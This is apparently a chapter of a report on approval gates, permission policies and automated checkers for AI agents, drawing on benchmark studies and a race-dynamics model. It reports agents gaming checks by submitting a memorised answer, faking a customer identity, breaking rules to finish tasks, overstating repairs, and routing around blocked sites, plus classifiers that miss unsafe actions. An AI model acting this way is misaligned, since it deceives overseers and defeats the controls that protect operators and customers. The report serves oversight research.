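Some tasks have a deadline shorter than a person's response. Suppose the retailer's agent buys surplus stock in online auctions, where every bid is binding and the agent has 30 seconds to answer a rival. In the simple queue described earlier, the share of requests that a reviewer clears within a time *t* is

1 − e^(−*t* / *mean time to clearance*)

With six agents and a mean clearance time of 10 minutes, the reviewer clears about 5 per cent of bids within 30 seconds and 78 per cent within 15 minutes. The agent would therefore lose nearly all auctions with a 30-second limit and about a fifth of those with a 15-minute limit.

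Other tasks involve too many small irreversible steps to review. If a retailer's agent answers 3,000 customer messages a day and a person spends 2 minutes checking each reply, the checks take 100 hours, a full day's work for about 13 people. Writing a reply by hand might take 3 minutes, so the agent would save only one minute per message. The retailer could pay for the checks, but it would probably not bother to use the agent.

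In a third group of tasks, the agent can get the feedback it needs only from the live system. Suppose the retailer's checkout fails only when thousands of customers buy at once. The sandbox copy has no customers, and simulated traffic helps only if it reproduces the cause of the fault, which nobody knows yet. The agent has to change a live setting, watch what happens and try again. Having a person approve each trial slows the diagnosis, and an agent barred from the live site may never find the cause.

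These three examples are hypothetical, and there seem to be no published counts of how many tasks companies lose in these ways. There is better evidence on tasks that require an action the rules forbid. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks that tell a coding agent to install a program in a particular system folder. Under the paper's strictest rules that folder is read-only, so no agent can do what the task asks without breaking the rules.

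### Coding agents under three levels of restriction

Davidovich and colleagues gave agents the same 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server, with and without restrictions. They tested 12 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times at each of three policy levels, for a total of 9,612 scored runs.

At the open level, the agent has administrator rights, unrestricted internet access and permission to write anywhere. The middle level removes only the administrator rights. The strictest level draws on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. It also limits the agent to 205 approved internet domains and makes most folders outside its workspace read-only. The operating system enforces the rules, but nobody tells the agent about them, so it sees only ordinary error messages.

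Under the strictest policy, the share of tasks completed fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and cost rose by 16 to 167 per cent across all 12 combinations. The table shows four of them, with the cost of one pass through all 89 tasks.

| Model and harness | Success, open | Success, strictest | Cost, open | Cost, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | $45.59 | $58.88 |
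| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | $113.89 | $138.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most. Each task had only three trials, so small differences between models mean little. Success also depends heavily on the harness. Under the strictest policy, Luna completed 53.9 per cent of tasks in Codex but only 25.5 per cent in Grok Build.

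Removing administrator rights caused most of the drop in success. The average success rate across the 12 combinations was 73.7 per cent at the open level, 61.4 per cent without those rights and 59.4 per cent under the strictest policy. A company that already runs its agents as ordinary users may therefore lose little more by also restricting the network and file system, at least on tasks like these.

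Seven of the 89 tasks could not be solved without breaking the strictest policy. Six required the agent to write to protected system folders. The seventh required a file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, which was not among the approved domains. Without these seven tasks, the average drop in success rate shrinks from about 14 points to 7.4, so roughly half of the drop came from tasks that had become impossible and the rest from tasks that had only become harder.

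Agents still "passed" the Hugging Face task 13 times. The task is to find the number of tokens in a dataset, and the benchmark checks only whether the answer file contains the right number. In one run that Davidovich and colleagues examined, the agent never obtained the data but submitted exactly 79586, the expected answer. They suggest that the model may have memorised it. An operator who looked only at the result would have thought the restriction had not affected the agent's ability to do the task.

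### Why agents seldom stopped early

On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, 16.4 per cent of runs timed out at the strictest level, up from 12.0 per cent at the open level. Wrong solutions rose from 12.8 to 15.5 per cent, but early stops rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent.

The error messages help explain this. A refused download looks like a broken website to an agent that doesn't know about the policy, so the agent naturally tries another site. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals, and one reached 171, although some of these were automatic retries by installation software. Davidovich and colleagues also ran Luna 100 times at each of the two levels on two selected tasks and read all 200 restricted runs. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, which they attribute almost entirely to workarounds, such as building a set of programming tools from source code when the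 agent could not install them normally. The success rate stayed at 84 per cent on one task and fell from 90 to 29 per cent on the other.

Workarounds can also cause an agent to fail a task. In one task, the agent has to install statistical software and use it to estimate some quantities. Under the strictest policy, all 36 runs failed, although 34 produced correct estimates. Each agent had put the software where only its own script could find it, so the benchmark's checks could not load it in a new session.

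Letting an agent keep trying an impossible task is expensive. Running Grok 4.5 on the seven blocked tasks cost about $1.30 at the open level and about $48 under the strictest policy, and this increase accounts for 60 per cent of its total rise in cost. Telling the agent what the policy forbids might avoid some of the expense, but the study did not test this.

Agents may have given up more often than the low rate of early stops suggests, because a failed run counted as an early stop only if it was among the shortest tenth of runs on that task. An agent that worked for half an hour and then reported that it could not finish would be counted as giving a wrong solution. The benchmark also gives no credit for stopping, though a retailer would much rather get a clear report of the obstacle than a migration that only appears to work.

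### Denial is not the same as approval

The agents in the study could not ask anyone for approval. A person could have approved the installation in the system folder with one reply, and the task would then have been late instead of impossible. The study therefore measures how agents perform when restricted actions are denied outright. Under the same restrictions, the agents would probably have completed more tasks with a prompt reviewer, but they might still have run out of time with a slow one.

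The restrictions also differ from a gate that requires approval only for irreversible actions. Such a gate would have allowed installations, because each agent worked in a disposable environment where a mistaken installation does no lasting harm. The losses of 7 to 18 points are relevant to companies that lock down coding agents as they do other software, but they are little evidence of what the retailer would lose by holding a tested migration for its engineer.

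*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing denial with approval. The system checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. After reading the email, the agent has to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so it needs further permissions.

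A language model writes the first rules and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that evaluates logical statements, checks whether a change would permit anything new. The system automatically applies changes that only remove permissions, but needs approval for changes that add any. On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, only 6 per cent of changes needed approval.

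Shi and colleagues compared several ways of handling those changes, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent. The agent completed more tasks when they approved every expansion automatically than when they kept the initial rules fixed. When a simulated careful reviewer could reject expansions, successful attacks fell to zero. Letting an agent request permissions as it works can therefore recover some of the tasks that fixed rules lose. The experiment did not measure how much delay a real reviewer would add.

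### What enforcement costs in tasks and computation

In default tests, with every expansion approved, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) offers some support from outside testing, reporting that a Progent agent with model-written rules completed 77.3 per cent of AgentDojo tasks and that generating the rules added only slightly to token use.

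CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts the agent more severely. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model receives only the user's request and writes a program that fixes the steps in advance. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted content but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, so it can block forbidden transfers. A malicious email can change a value the program uses but cannot add a step.

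A legitimate email cannot add a step to the program either. Suppose the retailer asks the agent to apologise to every customer whose order is late. If the agent learns from a supplier's message that some of the orders have been cancelled, those customers need refunds, but the program can issue them only if the first model included a step for cancelled orders. As in the checkout problem, the agent cannot plan the right action until it sees the external data.

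*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss with newer models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which a main agent delegates work to several others. Putting each agent under CaMeL reduced success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL's basic structure caused this loss, since the experiment had no rules about where data may go. Adding such rules could increase the loss.

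Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Some were hard to notice. For example, when one agent could not find records for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned the nearest alternative, and the main agent's program used it as if it were what had been requested. The study by Peters-Gill and colleagues shares an author with the original CaMeL work, so it is not a fully independent replication, but that overlap gives little reason to suspect that it exaggerates the loss.

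Earlier tests may have understated how much capability such designs sacrifice, because the tasks seldom required a change of plan. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced 60 tasks in which, as *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) notes, the agent may need information from outside sources to finish legitimate work. GPT-4o completed about half the tasks on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn while under attack. Most of the defences added to it kept success above 50 per cent on AgentDojo, but they all reduced it sharply on AgentDyn. The size of those losses is now mainly of historical interest because newer models plan better, but the results of Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that the underlying problem remains.

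CaMeL also requires much more computation. Davidovich and colleagues cite the original work's figure of 2.8 times the usual tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found almost the same overhead in a separate test with GPT-4o, where the median task used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens. Running time can increase by a larger factor than token use. In *AttriGuard* (2026), tasks under attack took an average of 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

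*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated checker that lets an agent revise a blocked action. The agents handled simulated airline bookings and shop orders. One version of the agent planned each step and proposed an action, which the checker could reject with an explanation. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went through anyway. This happened in fewer than 1.5 per cent of checked runs, so it had little effect on the totals.

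The planning and checking multiplied model calls by 1.6 to 2.2 and tokens by 2.0 to 2.8, while success changed by only a few points in either direction. But a gate that stopped every violation would have removed nearly all the successes unless the agent had found a legitimate way to finish. With the larger of the two models, GPT-OSS-20B, and a checker that had the full rules, the agent completed 23.3 per cent of the airline tasks, and every one of those runs broke a rule. In one shop task without the checker, a customer hesitated to prove their identity, so the agent tried the name "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, which the test system accepted.

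Sah and colleagues emphasise how rarely agents recovered after a block, but the agents were already weak, and the rejection seems to have made a fairly small difference. Agents succeeded in 18.7 per cent of runs where a rejection was the only error, compared with 21.3 per cent of runs with no problem. Both models were small, with 20 and 9 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to current frontier agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, an August 2026 survey, found no independent replication and rated the certainty of the finding as very low.

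| Design | Effect on tasks completed | Added computation |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 21.6 points fewer on average, 13.4 fewer with the two strongest models | About 2.8 times the tokens, with GPT-4o |
| Progent, with every expansion approved | Little change reported | Slightly more tokens |
| Checker with revisions | From 3.4 points fewer to 2.6 more | 2.0 to 2.8 times the tokens, 1.6 to 2.2 times the calls |

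The rows come from different tasks and models, so they cannot be used to rank the designs. They suggest that the number of tasks lost depends more on whether the agent can still change its plan than on how many actions the system checks. Progent checks every tool call but reportedly loses few tasks when its permissions can be expanded, whereas CaMeL loses many because it fixes the possible steps in advance.

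### Recovering tasks by redesigning them

Defenders of restrictions can argue that many tasks need a different method rather than more freedom. Davidovich and colleagues tested this by checking each task's official solution under the strictest policy. Fifty solutions worked unchanged, and for another 32 tasks they wrote a new solution that reached the required result within the rules.

Some of the old solutions used privileges that their tasks didn't require. The solutions to two DNA-design tasks installed software that only printed diagnostic information, so the new solutions left it out. The solution to a chess task installed a powerful chess program to find a move that a short script could find. Other rewrites took much more work. One had to build a login service inside the workspace because the agent could not create a user account on the system.

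Agents did not always find these routes. On the 32 tasks, their success fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent under the strictest policy, and the cost per task averaged 2.59 times its previous level. On the 50 tasks whose official solution still worked, success hardly changed. If agents could do as well on the 32 tasks with restrictions as without them, overall success would rise by about 5.7 points. To try to achieve that, an operator could install common tools in advance or tell the agent which folders and download sites it may use. The operator could also run a known solution to each task under the proposed rules, before any agent starts work, to see which tasks need this help.

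A workaround can defeat the purpose of a restriction. One rewritten solution downloaded identical copies of a model's files from an approved Amazon address because the policy blocked Hugging Face, the usual source. If the company had blocked Hugging Face to keep out models it had not vetted, completing the task this way would mean the policy had failed.

Redesign can also help with the other problems, though the 32 solutions do not test this. The retailer could approve a spending limit before an auction instead of approving each bid. It could approve standard replies to customers and have a person review only unusual ones. It could also let the agent try a new checkout setting on 1 per cent of customers and automatically restore the old setting if sales fall. Each change gives the reviewer less control over individual actions, and a trial on a few customers may not reproduce a fault that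 appears only under heavy load.

When a task itself requires a forbidden action, an agent cannot complete it by trying another method. Davidovich and colleagues could have told the agents to install the two programs in a permitted folder, but that would have changed the task, and they declined to do so. An agent can do such work only if the operator changes the instruction, relaxes the rule or has a person grant an exception.

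## Whether automated approval keeps an agent's work checkable

An automated gate avoids most of these losses because it allows nearly any action that does not look dangerous. But it approves one action at a time. The retailer also needs to know whether the finished migration does what it asked for, and an agent can pass every check and still deliver one that does not.

Suppose the agent prepares the migration in five steps, working on a copy of the data. It creates the new customer table, in which the marketing field defaults to "yes". It copies the names and addresses across. The new table rejects the format of the old marketing opt-outs, so the agent moves them to a temporary file to deal with later. It runs its tests, which compare the number of customers and orders before and after, and they pass. Then it deletes its temporary files. None of these steps is dangerous, since they all happen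 in the sandbox, and a gate would be right to allow all five. But the opt-outs were deleted with the temporary files, so the new table lists every customer as willing to receive marketing, which breaks the retailer's rule.

To stop a dangerous command, a gate has to judge one action and its likely effects. To check that the work follows the instruction, it needs the whole instruction, the whole result and some way to compare them. An agent can run only safe commands and still not do what it was asked, or it can complete a migration flawlessly using an administrator's password that nobody allowed it to use. A good record on dangerous commands is therefore weak evidence that a gate can judge finished work, and most of the published results for auto mode and Auto-review concern dangerous commands.

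### Ambiguous requests

Even for a single command, the danger may depend on what the user meant. Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode in April 2026 on requests that left the user's intent partly unclear (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They describe their test as the first independent evaluation of the system.

They wrote 128 prompts about four administrative chores: deleting old branches of code, cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit they were, how many items they seemed to cover, and whether they concerned a test system or a live one. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the queue also holds similarly named jobs that the agent must leave alone. A fixed rule based on the ticket, owner and system determined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

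Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the prompts in isolated containers with simulated tools and took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus then labelled each action as safe or unsafe under the rule. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

| | Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 253 | 81.0% (115 of 142) | 19.8% (22 of 111) |
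| Actions the classifier examined | 160 | 70.3% (64 of 91) | 31.9% (22 of 69) |
| Actions it did not examine | 93 | 100% (51 of 51) | 0% (0 of 42) |

More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode exempts some kinds of action that are usually easy to reverse. Whether this exemption is safe depends on what those actions can affect in a particular company. But the exemption explains only part of the result, since the classifier also missed most of the unsafe actions it did check.

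Auto mode slightly increased the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7 per cent with no permission checks to 32.8 per cent, a difference of about four tasks. Most of the gain came in service-restart tasks, where the classifier stopped some unauthorised restarts of live systems. Auto mode caught more of the unsafe actions when prompts were about live systems (25 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for test systems), but it also blocked more of the safe ones (35 per cent, compared with 9 per cent).

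These results do not contradict Anthropic's miss rate of 17 per cent, as Ji and colleagues stress. Anthropic's figure comes from cases in which an agent overreached during its employees' ordinary work, whereas the prompts in the independent test deliberately put forbidden items next to permitted ones with almost the same names. If one in ten of the retailer's dangerous actions were as ambiguous as those prompts and the rest resembled Anthropic's cases, the classifier would miss about 22 per cent. The independent test also used one model, four artificial settings and a single run of each prompt, so its exact percentages should not be applied to other work.

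Such cases are hard for auto mode because the classifier does not see the output of the agent's tools, so it may be unable to tell who owns a job. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing information. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, it now sees which changes are at risk. The current version may therefore do better than the one tested in April, at least on code, but none of the changes Anthropic lists would obviously help the classifier identify who owns a job on a cluster.

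### Instructions planted by an attacker

Auto mode has done much better in tests of prompt injection, where the danger comes from text written by an outsider rather than from a user's vague instructions. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode.

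However, auto mode explains little of this result, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average even with permission checks switched off. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of what a gate can add. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated.

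The zero success rate is also less certain than it looks, because ten attempts at one scenario are hardly independent. If each scenario counts only once, the true success rate on similar attacks could be as high as 4 per cent. The attackers had also tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, and a determined attacker would tune them against the current system. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. People have since reportedly circumvented automated approval, so the result is not a guarantee beyond the scenarios tested.

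### How well models judge finished work

An agent that resists every attack can still submit the wrong migration. The best evidence on whether another model would notice the mistake comes from programming. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models each review 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. Hidden tests, based on those written by the developers of real projects, determined which were wrong.

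None of the ten was a reliable reviewer. Seven were lenient and accepted between 77 and 95 per cent of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected between 41 and 58 per cent of the correct code. On average, the models' verdicts were right 53 per cent of the time. A measure called Youden's *J* allows for both kinds of error:

*J* = *share of wrong work rejected* − *share of correct work rejected*

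A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0. No model scored above 0.15.

The selection of cases partly explains these poor scores. Every piece of wrong code came from an agent that had reported the job as done, so the reviewers saw only the mistakes left after the agent had had a chance to fix those it could see. Each wrong piece also had a correct counterpart, written by the same model for the same request, so a reviewer could not go by the author's style or the difficulty of the job. The results are relevant to automated approval because reviewers at the end of an agent's work have to catch these leftover mistakes, but they don't show that models are useless at reviewing code in general.

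In ordinary use, far less than half of the work would be wrong, which makes a weak reviewer's rejections harder to trust. Suppose agents submit 2,000 changes and 100 are wrong. A reviewer that accepts 77 per cent of wrong work and has a *J* of 0.15 would reject 23 of the wrong changes and accept the other 77. It would also reject 152 correct changes, so about 87 per cent of its rejections would be mistaken.

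*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports better results on a different set of cases. Three Claude models reviewed 90 agent-written patches (small code changes) for Django, a web framework. Every patch had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but stronger tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the project's code and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high "effort", a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

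| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Average cost of a review, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

Across all 810 reviews, the models rejected 41 per cent of the wrong patches and 9 per cent of the correct ones. In most rejections of wrong patches, they identified the actual defect, so they were not just guessing. Judged by the stronger tests, about one in six of the Django patches that pass the benchmark is wrong. At that rate, a reviewer with these average rejection rates would reduce the share of wrong patches from 17 per cent before review to 11 per cent among those it accepts. That is good value for a few cents, but most of the wrong patches would still be accepted.

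Extra effort may help less than the table suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not require the behavior that the stronger test checks, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. When Shen and colleagues left those patches out, the data no longer showed that high effort beat low effort for any model, although only 23 wrong patches remained. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI reviewer check code before every upload, so their conclusion that no setting makes a strong gate goes against their commercial interest.

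Cuadron and Gupta took more care to make their hidden tests fair. Models from three families compared each written request with its tests, and the team had the request rewritten until all three models accepted it. But no person has yet reviewed those requests, so some of the code marked wrong in that study may also have failed a requirement that nobody had stated clearly.

### Errors that agent and checker share

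A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent. The share of work that is wrong and still gets through is

*share of work the agent gets wrong* × *share of those errors the checker misses*

Suppose an agent gets 5 per cent of its work wrong, and a checker misses 20 per cent of errors in general. If the two make mistakes independently, 1 per cent of the work is wrong but still approved. But if the checker misses 77 per cent of the particular errors that the agent overlooked, the figure is almost 4 per cent. Testing the checker on a random sample of errors would not reveal the difference.

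Mistakes overlap heavily between models. In their main experiment, Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the code left by the one before. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed on 16 per cent of the chains, and all ten completed another 16 per cent. If their failures had been independent, all ten would be expected to agree on fewer than one chain. Much of the overlap arises because some requests are harder than others. But the ten models came from four companies, so an operator can't assume that a checker from another developer will catch what the agent missed.

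Agents reported a request as done once their own tests passed, but passing these tests also did little to lower the chance of a mistake. A misunderstanding can easily affect both the work and the test. If the retailer's agent assumes that two accounts with the same email address belong to one person, it will merge the accounts of married couples who share an address. It may then write a test that looks for duplicate addresses, which will pass because those accounts have been merged. A second model that makes the same assumption would approve the script and the test. OpenAI's use of a separate reviewer removes the pressure to finish the task, but not the assumptions that both models learned in training.

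Shen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 was more likely to accept wrong patches when it could recall the project's official fix from its training. The finding is exploratory, but it is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks built from well-known public code.

An error that both models miss also affects later work. In the chains, a request was about twice as likely to fail if it followed an unnoticed mistake. The later requests were harder, which explains part of the difference, but agents failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they worked on the developers' own code. Agents later fixed only 14 to 33 per cent of the test failures. They did almost as well building on checked agent code as on human code, with an average loss of about one point, so agent-written code was not in itself the problem. Checking the work at the end of each stage can therefore save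 work even when no irreversible step follows.

### Evidence that makes checking easier

Tests help most when they come from someone who knows what the work is for. Cuadron and Gupta reran the chains, telling the agent "verification failed" whenever its work failed the hidden tests and giving it one chance to fix the work. Average completion rose from 51 to 59 per cent. The share of newly failing tests that agents fixed by the next request rose from 8–30 per cent, depending on the model, to 28–60 per cent. A fresh attempt without the message did not help. For two of the models, naming the failing test once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed.

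An agent making repairs without knowing what is wrong may break something else, and the share of chains in which an earlier test stopped passing at some point rose by 3 to 9 points. When the experimenters wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten, completion fell by at most 2 points, because the agent nearly always left the work in a passing state. A gate on finished work in a sandbox can therefore tolerate more false blocks than a gate that interrupts every command.

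The retailer has no hidden tests, so its engineer would have to write some. A test that compares the number of marketing refusals before and after the migration takes a few minutes to write, and it would reveal the loss in the five-step example, whichever step caused it. The engineer should write it before the agent starts and keep it where the agent cannot change it.

A record of what the work changed also gives the checker facts that don't depend on the agent's assumptions. Wu and colleagues built CAPER, a system that runs a command before judging it. They reduced the typical record from 62.5 kilobytes to 0.9 by keeping only changes and other events that matter. When they left out the lines showing how each file had changed, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8 to 13.7 per cent.

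They also found that a checker with the report did not need to know what the user had asked for. It allowed harm in only 1.0 per cent of the tasks when it saw the command and the report but not the conversation. This is probably because the hidden tool in these tasks always deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. The lost marketing requests are different, since a column full of "yes" looks wrong only to somebody who knows the instruction.

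Good evidence cannot make up for a weak checker. With a less capable model, the report cut false blocks from 53.9 to 4.9 per cent, but harm did not fall. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful change could get through if split across several commands that each look harmless. Comparing the start and end of a whole stage, as the engineer's list of differences does, covers that case better than a report on each command.

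The agent's own account can also help if the operator says what it must contain. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) gave two Claude models ten small jobs on a program of about 600 lines. The instruction for each run was either an ordinary request, like one a colleague might write, or a "delegation contract" that set out the goal, the files the agent could change, the tests it should run and the evidence it had to report. Three AI reviewers rated each result without knowing which kind of instruction had produced it.

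The rating for evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5. It improved in 22 of 30 matched pairs and fell in none. Agents rarely volunteered the details a reviewer would want:

| Part of the report | Ordinary request | Contract | Contract with a fixed report template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files, with reasons | 7% | 93% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Remaining risks | 0% | 0% | 100% |

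The last column covers only four runs. The contract increased the agents' token use by 13 per cent and the running time by 38 per cent, from about 33 seconds to 45. The extra 12 seconds are worthwhile if the report saves an engineer even a minute.

All 64 runs passed the hidden checks, with or without a contract, so there were no mistakes to find and the experiment does not show that better reports help reviewers find them. The reviewers also came from the same model family as the agents, and people might find a longer report tiresome. But the reports could be wrong. One agent claimed to have repaired four failing tests when only two had been failing, and one of the three reviewers did not object. It would be safer for a program to fill in the changed files and test results, and for the agent to add only what a program cannot supply, such as its doubts about the couples who share an address.

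### Testing an approval with planted errors

A company can test whether people check an agent's requests before approving them by planting errors in some of the requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks describe each agent's limits in claims that a test could disprove. For instance, a claim about how much an agent does without human approval would fail if the approval logs showed that people accepted requests by reflex. A high approval rate alone cannot prove that they did, but when a request contains a planted error, the company knows it should be rejected.

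At the retailer, somebody other than the engineer could remove 40 marketing refusals from a rehearsed result and send it to the gate as usual. The system must never run the altered version, whatever the engineer decides, and it should reveal the test straight afterwards. The retailer could test an automated gate with the same altered result. Both kinds of test should include some correct results, since a gate that rejects everything would catch every planted error.

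A few tests are enough to expose reflexive approval. Suppose the retailer plants five errors over a few months and expects the engineer to catch at least three. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors would pass 94 per cent of the time, while one who catches 13.6 per cent, like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, would pass 2 per cent of the time.

Showing that a gate rarely misses errors takes many more tests. A reviewer would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row before the retailer could be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate was below 5 per cent. That is impractical for an engineer who sees one migration a week, and so many false alarms would use up the attention that the tests are meant to protect. It is easy for an automated gate, because 59 tests at 8.6 cents per review cost about $5 and the retailer can repeat them whenever the developer updates the model.

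The same method can check the tests an agent writes. In two of the jobs Schmalbach set, the agent had to write missing tests for an existing program. The experimenter then broke the program in a way that its old tests could not detect, for example by removing the check on login tokens. The agents' new tests caught the fault every time.

The usefulness of the result depends on which errors are planted. A gate that stops an obvious command to delete a database may still approve the migration that lost the marketing requests. The best source of planted errors is therefore the retailer's own history, especially work that an agent reported as finished and somebody later found to be wrong. The retailer can keep a copy of each such case and its corrected version, then put both through the gate.

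## Whether competition will wear the safeguards down

Planted errors, independent tests and an engineer at the live database all take time. If one of the retailer's competitors skips them and nothing goes wrong, the competitor finishes first. A company that skips a gate gains speed at once, while the harm is rare, comes later and falls partly on other people. Competition could therefore wear safeguards down even at companies that would rather keep them.

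### Two companies and one gate

Suppose two companies sell database migrations done by agents. Together they make $100,000 a month in profit, which they share equally if they work at the same speed. Each can keep an engineer's approval before the live run or skip it. If only one skips it, that company delivers sooner and takes $70,000 of the profit. Skipping also adds a 1 per cent chance each month of an accident that does $3 million of damage, or $30,000 a month on average. The company pays only a third of the damage, and its clients and their customers bear the rest.

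| | Second company keeps the gate | Second company skips the gate |
|---|---|---|
| First company keeps the gate | First $50,000, second $50,000 | First $30,000, second $60,000 |
| First company skips the gate | First $60,000, second $30,000 | First $40,000, second $40,000 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $10,000 more by skipping the safeguards, whatever its rival does. But if both skip them, each makes $40,000 instead of the $50,000 it would make if both kept them. Neither wins business from the other, and outsiders suffer an average of $40,000 in damage a month.

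Companies would be slow to discover the mistake from experience. At these odds, 89 per cent of those that skip the gate get through the first year without an accident, and their managers could easily conclude that they never needed it.

The outcome depends on how much business the faster company wins and how much of the damage it pays for. Skipping the safeguards stops being profitable if the company has to pay for more than two thirds of the damage, or if being faster brings it less than $60,000 of the profit instead of $70,000. A rival gains much less of a lead by skipping a gate that takes seconds, or a human check at one step in a hundred, than by skipping human approval of every step.

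The two companies also compete again every month. If each could see when the other dropped its gate and would respond by dropping its own, both would have a good reason to keep their gates. Compared with both keeping the gate, the first to drop it would gain $10,000 for one month and then lose $10,000 in every later month. But clients and competitors rarely see a company's internal approvals, so the first to drop its gate might keep its advantage for a long time.

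### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar problem for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. It suggests the model can also apply to other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

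If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level. Consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *s* × *e* × *ε*/*μ*.
2. The team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning. In that case its project is now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*.

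The teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its own safety level alone, a situation that economists call a Nash equilibrium. With two teams, full enmity and a *μ* of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time.

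Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table shows the results of all three formulas for two fully hostile teams with a *μ* of 1, and then changes one condition at a time.

| Chance of disaster | Two hostile teams | Five teams instead of two | Half the enmity | Skill matters more (*μ* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
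| No team knows any capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 8% |
| Every team knows all capabilities | 67% | 83% | 42% | 23% |

The risk falls when skill matters more than cutting corners, because a team then gains little by taking chances. It also falls when teams care less about losing, and usually when there are fewer of them. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

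Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. Secrecy about gates would not necessarily help, however, because the two migration companies could sustain an agreement only if they could see each other's precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

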